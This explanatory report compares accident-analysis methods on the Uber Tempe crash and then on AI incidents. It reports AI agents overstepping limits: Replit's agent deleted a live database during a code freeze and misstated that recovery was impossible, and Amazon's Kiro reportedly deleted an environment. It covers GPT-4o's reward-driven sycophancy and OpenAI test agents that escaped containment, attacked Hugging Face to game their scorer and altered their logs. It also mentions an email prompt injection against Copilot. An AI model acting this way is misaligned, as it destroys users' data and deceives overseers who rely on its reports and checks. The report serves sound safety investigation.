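"Routine violation" also contains a judgement that the evidence only partly supports, because in HFACS it means a habitual breach that management tolerates. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule, then dismissed nine and retrained nine. Uber did not tolerate the breaches it found, but it usually checked the recordings only after someone had reported a problem, so it had little idea how many other operators were breaking the rule.

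The standard four levels stop at the organisation, which leaves no place for Arizona's rules. Some later versions add one.

### Mapping decisions up to government

Jens Rasmussen devised the AcciMap method in 1997. The analyst lists everyone with some responsibility for safety and places them on levels, from the people at the scene up to government. The analyst then records what each of them did or failed to do, and draws arrows to show how one decision affected another.

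Stanton and colleagues used eight levels and identified 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events. They placed the lack of international and national standards for testing automated cars at the top. As background, they explain that Uber was testing in Arizona because California had revoked its cars' registrations in a dispute over permits and Arizona's governor had encouraged the company to test there. The map also covers the city's decision to build a brick path on the central reservation. The path looked like part of a crossing, and the city replaced it with rocks after Herzberg's death.

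This format records the disabling of Volvo's braking as a decision somebody made, with an arrow from it to the car's failure to stop. For an investigator who wants to know what the designer contributed, this is better than HFACS. Its weakness is that it uses the same arrow for different kinds of causal claim. An arrow from the disabled braking to the collision represents a physical mechanism that engineers can test, while an arrow from missing international standards to Uber's conduct represents a guess about what Uber would have done under different rules.

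A map also doesn't correct errors in the facts used to build it. The researchers relied on the NTSB's preliminary report and news coverage because the investigation wasn't finished. They wrote that the road had no lighting, but the NTSB found that streetlights would have lit Herzberg's path well enough for the operator to see her. They also thought Uber had disabled Volvo's braking to avoid an erratic ride, rather than because of the radar and brake conflicts.

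### Asking which controls should have worked

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident happens when the people, rules and machines that should keep a process within safe limits fail to do so. CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP) is the method for applying the model to accident investigations.

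The analyst first defines the hazard, which in Tempe was a self-driving car on a collision course with a person. The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows who or what could have prevented the hazard, what instructions they gave and what information they received back. For each controller, the analyst asks what it should have done, what it did, and why that made sense given the information it had. Finally, the analyst looks for problems in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication, and recommends changes.

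The table applies the third step to the NTSB's facts. Where the final column goes beyond reasons that Uber gave, it is inference.

| Controller | Responsibility | What happened | Why it may have made sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Watch the road and take over | Looked at her phone | She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and nobody had reprimanded her |
| Engineers | Make sure that something would brake for a pedestrian | Held back hard braking and left Volvo's system off | They feared false alarms and interference, and expected the operator to step in |
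| Managers | Keep enough protection when changing the tests | Removed the second operator | A new tablet had simplified the second operator's job, and the change let Uber run more cars |
| Supervisors | Notice operators who were not watching | Rarely reviewed recordings | They mostly relied on reports of violations |
| Arizona | Check that companies could test safely | Required no safety plan | The state wanted the industry's investment |

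Read together, the rows show that engineers and managers each relied on a safeguard that the other group was reducing. Engineers had weakened the automatic protections because they expected the operator to compensate, while managers were removing the colleague who might have kept her attentive.

The other problem is that supervisors relied partly on operators to report each other. Once each car had only one operator, no colleague was there to see the phone. The NTSB criticised both the use of a single operator and the lack of video reviews, but it did not say that having only one operator made the lack of reviews matter more. An analyst who has to draw the flow of information is more likely to see this connection.

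CAST does not guarantee this. Stanton and colleagues used it and concluded that the failures mainly concerned control, not feedback. Yet the unwatched recordings described in the NTSB's final report are a clear failure of feedback. Asking why an action made sense to someone can also invite speculation, particularly if that person is an unreliable witness. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but its logs showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

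Safety engineers can also use Leveson's model before anything has gone wrong, using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Simon Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied this method to a published safety argument about controlling an AI agent that might act against its developer's wishes. He found that it could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss. Because there was no accident to compare these causes with, his study is better evidence that STPA produces useful questions about AI than that it identifies causes correctly.

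In brief, the four methods treat Uber's decisions as follows. The HFACS and AcciMap entries follow Stanton and colleagues.

| Method | Operator's monitoring | Emergency braking | Company oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five whys | The start of one chain | Easily missed | The end of a chain, if the analyst gets that far |
| HFACS | An error and a violation | Part of the technological environment | Inadequate supervision and planning |
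| AcciMap | One of 39 linked factors | A decision by Uber's engineers | Poor risk analysis, in the absence of testing standards |
| CAST | A safeguard Uber relied on without checking | Protections weakened because the operator was there | Missing information about what operators were doing |

### How the methods compare

Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap for a proposed British road-accident investigation body. Of the methods they compared, only AcciMap and CAST covered all six system levels, from equipment to government. AcciMap also met six of Rasmussen's seven principles about how accidents happen, while most others met five, and it scored best on practical matters such as ease of use.

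These scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers assigned them after applying the methods themselves. The RAC Foundation's *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019), the version written for the project's sponsor, describes the comparison as based on expert judgement. The researchers also acknowledged that AcciMap's success against Rasmussen's principles was perhaps no surprise, since Rasmussen invented it. The scores show which levels each method directs an analyst towards, but not whether the factors found there were real causes.

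Neville Stanton had earlier examined the Williston crash with Victoria Banks and Katherine Plant in *Driver error or designer error* (2018), using the Perceptual Cycle Model. In this model, people's expectations guide what they look at, and what they see changes their expectations. If a driver's car has steered itself without trouble for half an hour, his inattention looks, under this model, like a predictable result of the job the designer gave him. The analysis helps explain the crash, but it applied one model to one crash, and the driver had died, so nobody could ask him what he had expected.

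Investigators may not need a broader method to trace causes to the designer or the organisation. In an earlier comparison that Stanton and colleagues cite, Peter Underwood and Patrick Waterson analysed the 2007 derailment of a passenger train at Grayrigg in northern England. They used AcciMap, STAMP and a method used by Australia's transport safety investigators, which is based on the Swiss cheese model. All three covered the whole system. STAMP reflected systems theory most clearly, but the other two presented their findings more concisely, and the researchers concluded that the Swiss cheese model was still a workable choice.

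Several researchers independently analysed the 2014 sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol, which killed more than 300 people, so their studies can be compared to see whether different analysts find the same causes. One of these studies, *System Theoretic Safety Analysis of the Sewol-Ho Ferry Accident in South Korea* (Leveson and Kwon, 2017), used CAST. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared two AcciMap studies of the sinking with two that used STAMP.

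| Comparison | Overlap in the causes identified |
|---|---|
| Two STAMP studies | 65% |
| Two AcciMap studies | 38% |
| AcciMap compared with STAMP | 8% |

So the choice of method affected the result even more than the choice of analyst. If two competent teams can investigate the same sinking and agree on only 8% of the causes they identify, one team's omission of a design factor is poor evidence that the design played no part.

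The percentages are uncertain, since each of the first two comes from a single pair of studies. An earlier version of the comparison, *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2017), reported 61% for STAMP and 31% for AcciMap. Whoever compares the studies has to decide whether "poor training" in one is the same cause as "no evacuation drills" in another, and that decision can change the overlap. The earlier version also found that each study's recommendations reflected its analyst's focus and knowledge.

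Later tests had similar results. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, compared AcciMap, CAST and a newer method called AcciNet. Results from all three had only weak to moderate correlations, but different analysts agreed significantly more when they used CAST. This may be because CAST has fixed questions, while AcciMap has no standard list of categories. Their companion study, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, examined whether the methods find the right factors and concluded that users need more evidence before they can rely on them with confidence.

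Tracing a chain of events is quick and each link is easy to check, but it can miss the designer altogether. AcciMap and CAST are much more likely to include the designer, but they rely more on the analyst's judgement. Neither kind of method measures how much each factor contributed or requires the analyst to show that removing a factor would have made any difference.

### Cutting the list down

The counterfactual test can supply what these methods lack. An investigator can use AcciMap or CAST to produce a long list, then specify a realistic alternative for each item and look for evidence of what would have happened. The NTSB's report on Tempe contains enough evidence to do this for many items. The NTSB did not make the assessments in the last column.

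| Change | Likely effect | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Operator watches the road | Probably enough time to avoid the crash | Cause |
| Volvo's emergency braking stays on | No collision in 17 of 20 simulations, and an impact below 10 mph in the other three | Cause |
| Software keeps an object's history and expects people to cross anywhere | In Uber's simulation of its updated software, braking more than 4 seconds before impact | Cause |
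| Software brakes at once in an emergency | Impact at roughly 32 to 35 mph instead of 39 | Affected severity at most |
| Second operator, or regular video reviews | Phone use less likely | Contributing factor |
| Arizona requires a safety plan | Uber might have monitored its operators better | Possible contributing factor |
| Shorter shifts | Little, as she had been driving for about 45 minutes | Remove |
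| Better street lighting | Little, as the road was already lit | Remove |
| A policy on fatigue | None, as investigators found no sign of fatigue | Remove |

The first row needs the most care because the NTSB appears to have underestimated how long an attentive operator would have had to notice Herzberg and start braking. It calculated two to four seconds. The Board subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time remaining before impact, as if a braking car covered as much ground as one travelling at a constant speed. From 44 mph, the car would have stopped in about 70 feet, which it covered in about 1.1 seconds at full speed. The operator could therefore have started hard braking nearly a second later than the Board assumed.

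In *Death By Uber Part 2*, Green rejects the Tempe police's conclusion that an attentive driver would have avoided the crash. He objects that the police applied data on ordinary drivers to someone supervising a self-driving car, and he calls their visibility test misguided. In that test, an officer driving at 5 mph saw a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. This shows that a person was visible at that distance, but not how soon an operator would have noticed one.

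Green's point about supervisors also applies to the NTSB's calculation. Unlike an ordinary driver, a supervisor who sees a pedestrian has to decide whether the car will brake before doing so herself. Uber expected its operators to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent, and the software gave no alert when it began its one-second wait. Even a watchful operator might have lost time waiting for the car to act. She would probably still have avoided the crash or hit Herzberg more slowly, but the design made her task harder than an ordinary driver's.

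The evidence on Volvo's braking is fairly strong. Volvo ran the simulations itself, assumed its sensors worked perfectly and had an interest in the result. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the top of the system's range for pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, re-enacted the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

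The alternative still has to be realistic. Because of the interference, Uber could not have safely left Volvo's system on just by changing a setting. It would have had to change its radar frequencies and work out with Volvo which system's commands took priority. It did both within nine months of the crash, so the alternative was feasible, though it might have delayed testing.

Removing the one-second wait alone would have achieved little, though it looks like the most damning of Uber's decisions, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. At that rate, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the software's maximum braking, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. The rough estimate of 32 to 35 mph in the table is based on these figures.

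Raising the build-up limit alone would have had no effect, because the software would still have waited. If Uber had made both changes, as it later did, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 23 mph, a collision she would have been much more likely to survive. As with the pallet truck's alert and battery, an investigator who tested each setting separately would underestimate the effect of each.

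Remote factors are harder to test this way. No simulation can show what Uber would have done if Arizona had asked for a safety plan. ICAO's looser definition of a contributing factor suits such factors better. Even so, for a request to have helped, the state would have had to ask about inattentive operators, reject a weak answer and make Uber do something that worked. Without evidence for each of these steps, the lack of a request can be listed only as a possible factor.

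An item removed from the list of causes can still matter to an investigation. Uber failed to give the operator a drug test after the crash, although its policy required one. The failure came too late to contribute to the crash, but it supports the Board's finding that the company applied its safety policies inconsistently, and it may deserve a recommendation.

The remaining items on the list include two design decisions that the NTSB left out of its statement of cause. One was disabling Volvo's automatic braking, and the other was having the software discard an object's history. Simulations support including both. The Board did name Uber's "inadequate safety culture", which may well explain these decisions, but investigators can't remove a safety culture in a simulation to test whether Herzberg would have survived.

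## How have recent AI failures been attributed?

The NTSB had the car's logs, so it could test changes to Uber's software, and it had no product to defend. No safety board investigated any of the five AI failures below. The public accounts of their causes come mostly from the companies involved, their customers and employees, and the people suing them. Outside researchers read the AI agents' records only in the most recent case, from July 2026, and they corrected part of the account.

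### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with an AI agent made by Replit. Replit's customers describe the software they want, and the agent writes it. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing. SaaStr later wrote that he had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

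Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not blame the customer. According to Fortune (2025), he called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". Replit began to separate the development database from the live one, and promised easier recovery and a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

The Stack, a technology news site, was more critical of Lemkin. The agent had told him that it could not restore the data, and he believed it, although Replit's introductory guide explained how to roll back a database. He eventually recovered the data.

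This criticism applies only to the recovery. Reading the guide would have spared Lemkin some worry, but the agent would still have deleted the database. He told Fortune that if he had known more about AI, "the same things would have happened", but he would have challenged the agent's claim.

The deletion was possible because Replit used one database for both development and live data, and let the agent change it. SaaStr's account asked "Our fault?" and admitted that nobody there had realised this. Replit offered the product to people who were not programmers, so SaaStr should be compared with them rather than with professional programmers, who might well have checked. Many non-programmers would also have assumed that the live data was separate. Lemkin also had no way to enforce the freeze. He could only type it as an instruction and rely on the agent to obey.

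A separate live database would have prevented the loss whatever the agent did. This safeguard was feasible, since Replit started introducing it within days. Replit states in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the live database.

Customers can still lose data when they publish a new version of an app, because Replit then applies structural changes from the development database to the live one. It asks the customer to approve changes that could remove data. If a customer has renamed a table and doesn't confirm the rename when asked, the table's data is lost. A future deletion could therefore look like the customer's mistake, and an investigator would have to check how clear the on-screen question was.

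Nobody has publicly explained why the agent issued the command. The agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty, and that it had destroyed "months of work", though the project was only nine days old. It was also wrong about the recovery. A language model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened inside the model, so the agent's account is poor evidence of the cause.

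The behaviour could have come from the underlying models, from Replit's instructions to them or from something in Lemkin's long conversation. The Stack reported that the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. CPO Magazine reported that Replit was starting a "postmortem", but no outsider appears to have examined the logs.

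AI incident databases can't fill this gap if they rely on the same posts. An AI-generated entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's monitor of AI news reports, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), describes a "permanent data loss" that did not occur.

Replit's new safeguard protects only its own customers. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, October 2026) described reports that an agent had wiped the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. If the programme makers knowingly granted that access, their decision as deployers was a clearer cause of the loss than anything Lemkin did in the Replit case.

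### Amazon and its coding agent

In December 2025, a disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, affected Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported in 2026 that the disruption had lasted 13 hours and involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. PC Gamer reports that these people said engineers had let Kiro resolve a problem without intervention, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

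Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A role (a set of permissions) had been set up incorrectly, and Amazon wrote that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The disruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim of a second incident.

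Part of this argument is strong, because a deployer can limit the damage an agent can do without predicting its decisions. If the role had not allowed deletion of the environment, Kiro's decision would have done no harm. Amazon could also correct access settings at once.

But AI could still have been a cause. An engineer *could* have done the same thing by hand, as Amazon argued, but the counterfactual test is whether the engineer *would* have. If most engineers with those permissions would have chosen a less drastic repair, then Kiro's choice was a cause as well as the permissions. Gizmodo similarly objected that although a person could have made this error, no person did. In its statement, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything.

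It is also unclear who the "user" was. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). That wording suggests that the engineer may not have known about the extra permissions or set them. If an administrator or an automatic process assigned them, "user error" describes a failure in how Amazon managed access. Amazon also designed and deployed Kiro and employed the engineer, so attributing the incident to the user rather than the AI still places the cause inside the company.

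The newspaper also reported that AWS had given its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which changes normally require. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder, an AI news site, saw a tension between this and the explanation of user error. Mandatory peer review is an organisational safeguard that was missing in December and that no individual engineer could have supplied. Adding it is not an admission of fault, and Amazon said it tries to learn from every incident.

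Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week. This target could encourage engineers to delegate repairs to AI that they would otherwise do themselves, but nobody has produced evidence that it affected this repair.

The most important missing facts are whether Kiro requested authorisation before it acted and, if so, what the request said. Amazon said that by default Kiro "requests authorisation before taking any action". If the engineer approved a request, an investigator would want to see how it described the consequences. If someone had turned the requests off, the investigator would need to know who did so and whether AWS allowed it. Amazon wrote an internal report on the incident but has not published it. Amazon and the employees who spoke to the newspaper both have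 reasons to slant their accounts, since Amazon sells Kiro and some of the employees were sceptical of AI tools.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court that August. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

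The family of a teenager who died by suicide called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They alleged that ChatGPT had validated his plans instead of discouraging them, and that OpenAI's monitoring software had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in his messages.

In November 2025, OpenAI responded to a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide by saying that the harm resulted from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The company cited terms that require teenagers to have a parent's consent and forbid users to bypass safeguards or use ChatGPT for self-harm (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to sources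 of help more than 100 times and that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions (The Decoder, *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*).

Neither document is an investigation. A complaint sets out the claimant's best case, and lawyers writing an answer usually include every defence they might later need, as the "and/or" suggests.

Even so, OpenAI's list combines two different arguments, because use can be against the terms and still be foreseeable. The US regulators and judges who dealt with overloaded truck wheels and inattentive Tesla drivers asked whether the manufacturer could have expected the misuse, and a clause in the terms doesn't settle that. A company can easily foresee that teenagers will use a free chatbot without asking their parents. OpenAI had also foreseen that people would bring up suicide. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three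 weeks after Adam's death, it wrote that it tested its models' answers to questions about suicide before release.

The argument that he disguised his purpose is stronger. No designer can recognise the real purpose behind every message, and a chatbot that refused to discuss anything dark would fail many people, including some in distress. But the family alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged more than 200 of his messages. If so, it detected signs of danger despite any disguise, and investigators would need to establish what the product did next.

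The 100 referrals are similarly evidence both that OpenAI had built in a warning and that the warning repeatedly failed to change the course of the conversations. Neither side's totals show the order of events. An investigator would need to know whether the referrals continued until the end, what ChatGPT wrote after each one, and whether anything happened when the software flagged a message. After the family sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts to parents when it determines that a teenager may be in distress, as ThePrint reported, but nobody can know whether such an alert would have saved Adam.

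Suicide rarely has a single cause, but under ICAO's definition ChatGPT's design contributed to Adam's death if a different design would have made it less likely. Listing his own actions among the events would not imply that a 16-year-old in crisis was at fault.

No court appears to have ruled on the family's claims. In July 2026, a San Francisco judge was organising about two dozen suits over harm linked to ChatGPT, and the claimants' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Eight state attorneys general also filed suits on 14 October. These mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

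More cases could help separate the user's contribution from the design's, as they did in NHTSA's second Autopilot review. However, lawsuits leave out everyone ChatGPT helped or did not harm.

### OpenAI's flattering update

Two weeks after Adam's death, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The update came too late to have contributed to Adam's death, but his family also accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery.

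OpenAI first attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to having relied too much on short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). The software developer Simon Willison found this explanation "relatively thin". He wrote on his blog that the longer account, published on 2 May, reminded him of a good report on a computer outage (Willison, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*).

The longer account traces the fault through training. OpenAI has the model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

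Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Testing one change at a time had the same weakness in the pallet truck case.

OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release but had no specific test for sycophancy, which its own published principles discouraged. Its other tests of behaviour looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

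The trial was a weak check for this fault because, like the new training signal, it partly measured whether users liked the responses. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery could be expected to do well on both.

Users' ratings had helped teach OpenAI's model to flatter, but the company wrote that interpreting this feedback was "ultimately our responsibility". It promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the measurements looked good.

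OpenAI's account of the release decision is probably true, since a company has little reason to invent a mistake of its own, but it is incomplete. OpenAI didn't say who made the decision or whether commercial pressure affected it. Its explanation of the training is less certain. OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no figures for how much each signal counted or what happened when it removed one. It also gave no evidence of how the update had affected people who were already vulnerable.

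Six months later, OpenAI answered the Raine family's lawsuit with a list of kinds of misuse. The facts differ, since nobody had broken OpenAI's terms to get flattery from the April update. The stakes also differ. In May 2025, OpenAI could repair the fault by restoring an older model, and admitting the mistake had few consequences for the company. In *Raine*, an admission could help to establish liability, and OpenAI also faced dozens of similar claims.

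### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were running on an unreleased model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, and were supposed to be solving problems in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI published a 37-page report in August. On the same day, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, written at OpenAI's request.

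*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises both reports. OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the staff running the test. The company discovered that its agents were responsible only on 20 July, about a week after the attack peaked and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI also found that the agents behaved worst when they had a very large budget and a task that might be impossible.

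The agents had improvised a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the hardest 22%. OpenAI says difficulty made the agents more inclined to cheat. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because hard problems also give anyone more to discuss.

METR and Redwood read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. The researchers found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they could already produce by illegitimate means. Media accounts had commonly described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers.

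The correction changes which remedies look useful. OpenAI could have concentrated on protecting the answers if the agents had been trying to obtain them. But the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, and better protection would have done little to remove that motive.

Reasoning that an agent writes before it acts is better evidence than the Replit agent's confession, which came afterwards and in response to an accusation. But such reasoning is still not a complete record of what caused the action. These agents had also put considerable effort into altering the logs of their actions, so investigators could not assume that every log was accurate.

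OpenAI limited the outside review to 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led to the attack had begun in May. OpenAI's own report covers the longer period but omits the prompt that its researchers gave the agents. Without the prompt, outsiders can't tell whether the researchers encouraged the agents to succeed by any means or failed to rule out attacks on other companies. As a result, the people who designed the test have been examined less closely than the agents.

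### What companies meant by "user error"

| Incident | Who wrote the main accounts | What they had at stake | Did outsiders see the logs? | The user's part, as the accounts describe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Lemkin and Replit | His project and credibility; customers' trust in the product | None known | Relied on a default that gave the agent access to live data |
| Amazon | Amazon and unnamed employees | Sales of Kiro; possible grievances about AI tools | None known | Had permissions that were too broad |
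| *Raine* | Lawyers for each side | Damages, and the outcome of similar suits | None known | Used ChatGPT against its terms |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI | Its reputation | None known | Gave honest ratings |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI, METR and Redwood | OpenAI's reputation and possible liability; the reviewers' future access | Yes, for one week of activity | No outside user was involved |

In these accounts, "user error" refers to a permission that was too broad, and "misuse" refers to a breach of terms that the company wrote. In both cases, the company had decided what its product would do when a user behaved that way. None of the accounts establishes that a user made a slip, such as pressing the wrong key. The engineer at Amazon may have approved a request too quickly, but Amazon has not said so.

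Companies are still right that users and deployers control permissions, and that this control matters. A developer often can't know which of a customer's databases is irreplaceable. An agent without access to anything important would be safe but not very useful. If an agent asked for approval at every step, people would learn to approve without reading, much as drivers learn to touch the wheel when a warning appears.

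How far this supports a company's case depends on who chose the permission and what they knew. A professional deployer might turn off a clear approval step, give an agent full access to its live systems and ignore a narrower setting that would have been enough. That decision would be a cause of any resulting failure, and one the developer had tried to prevent. Lemkin was in nearly the opposite position, because Replit had granted the access by default, he didn't know about it, and the product gave him no way to withdraw it.

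It is unclear how far Amazon's engineer was at fault. The case would fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone if someone else set the access role and the engineer takes the blame. It would not fit if the engineer knowingly bypassed Kiro's request for approval. Amazon could settle much of this by publishing the role's history and Kiro's log.

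## How can an investigator separate user, designer and model causes in an AI incident?

If Amazon published Kiro's log, investigators would learn what the agent did, but not whether it would have done the same after a different instruction or with an approval step. Although nobody can repeat the flight of Lion Air 610, investigators with the right model and records could test this by repeating the agent's task a hundred times, then changing one thing and repeating it again.

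Separating these causes is more necessary for AI than for cars or aircraft, and in some ways harder. In the Tempe crash, the NTSB traced the late braking partly to a one-second wait that Uber's engineers had written into the software. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from training, so when an agent deletes the wrong files, investigators usually can't trace the deletion to a line of code. The same request can also produce different results, because the model generates its words partly at random. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that even setting the randomness to zero does not make a provider's model fully repeatable, because rounding varies slightly with how the provider's computers group requests.

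Developers update and withdraw models, so the version that failed may no longer be available. "The designer" can also be more than one organisation, because there is often a deployer between the developer and the user. One company may train the model, another may build an agent on it, and a third may give that agent access to its own files.

### Sorting the possible causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted methods from fields such as aviation to incidents involving agents. They sort causes into three groups:

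- **System factors** are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, human feedback, training methods, the standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that connects the model to its user and tools.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular use, such as an unclear request, a tool with too much access, or a web page that contains hidden malicious instructions.
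- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a sound plan incorrectly.

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only to describe agents' behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do. They treat cognitive errors as results of the system and its context. An investigator who finds a cognitive error therefore still has to explain it, much as an aviation investigator has to explain pilot error.

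Investigators need different evidence for each group of factors. Change logs and training records help identify system factors, while the user's request and the tools' documentation help identify contextual ones. The agent's written reasoning and actions can help with all three groups. Without them, an investigator may be unable to choose between explanations. In 2025, for example, researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the email's hidden commands for the user's, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

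In an invented case, an architecture firm uses an AI agent to manage its shared drive. A software company built the agent on another company's model, and the firm gave the agent permission to delete any file. An architect types "clear out the old drawings for the library project", meaning drawings that later revisions have replaced. The agent deletes everything more than a year old, including signed drawings that the firm must keep. The drive has no way to recover them.

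| Possible cause | Group | Evidence | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Old" could mean replaced or merely old | Contextual | The request | The architect |
| The agent could delete any file | Contextual | Permission records | The practice |
| The file list showed dates but not revision numbers | Contextual | The tool's output | The software company |
| The agent did not have to ask before deleting | System | Scaffolding code and logs | The software company |
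| A model update made deletion without checking more likely | System | Change logs and runs on the earlier version | The model's developer |
| The agent treated age as proof that a drawing was out of date | Cognitive | Its reasoning and actions | Depends on what produced the error |

The last column is an addition to the framework. An investigator needs it to divide cause between the parties, because the framework's groups of factors do not correspond to individual parties. In this case, the contextual factors alone involve the architect, the practice and the software company.

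Ezell and colleagues warn that system and contextual factors can overlap. They give the example of a reward function, the formula that scores a model's behaviour during training, which is part of the system but also expresses the goal of a task. They advise analysts to use whichever group most helps them find a remedy. The missing revision numbers are another borderline case, because the file list is a tool but also a fixed feature of the product. The choice of group does no harm as long as the investigator also records who could have added the numbers. It matters more if someone counts incidents by group, since the totals would partly reflect how each analyst classified borderline cases.

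### Replaying the incident

So far, every row of the table is a hypothesis. To test them, the investigator can:

1. Restore the same model version, system prompt, scaffolding and settings, with a copy of the drive as it was before the request.
2. Compare the restored run with the log of the original, to check that the copy behaves in the same way.
3. Decide what counts as a failure, then run the original request many times and count the failures.
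4. Change one factor, run the task as many times again, and compare the two rates.
5. Test combinations of changes, especially where two factors might depend on each other.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used repeated runs of this kind to explain thousands of unexpected behaviours. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 runs. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range that the code did not produce. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 runs.

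In one case, investigators found that a model had invented a file name when it used a tool because a line in the system prompt told it to respond with "NO other text". Without that line, the model pointed out that the file was missing. Someone who read only the failed run might well have blamed the model for making things up, although whoever wrote the instruction could have prevented the error.

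The table below gives invented results for the architecture practice. A run counts as a failure if the agent deletes at least one signed drawing. The clearer request is "delete the drawings that a later revision has replaced". In the runs with a confirmation step, the agent lists what it plans to delete and waits for approval. A simple program stands in for the architect and rejects any list in which it finds a signed drawing.

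| Condition | Failures in 100 runs | 95% confidence interval | Reduction in percentage points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 18 | 12% to 27% | – |
| Clearer request | 16 | 10% to 24% | 2 (−9 to 12) |
| Confirmation step | 2 | 1% to 7% | 16 (8 to 25) |
| Previous model version | 5 | 2% to 11% | 13 (4 to 22) |

The confidence intervals show how far chance could have moved each result. A negative reduction means an increase.

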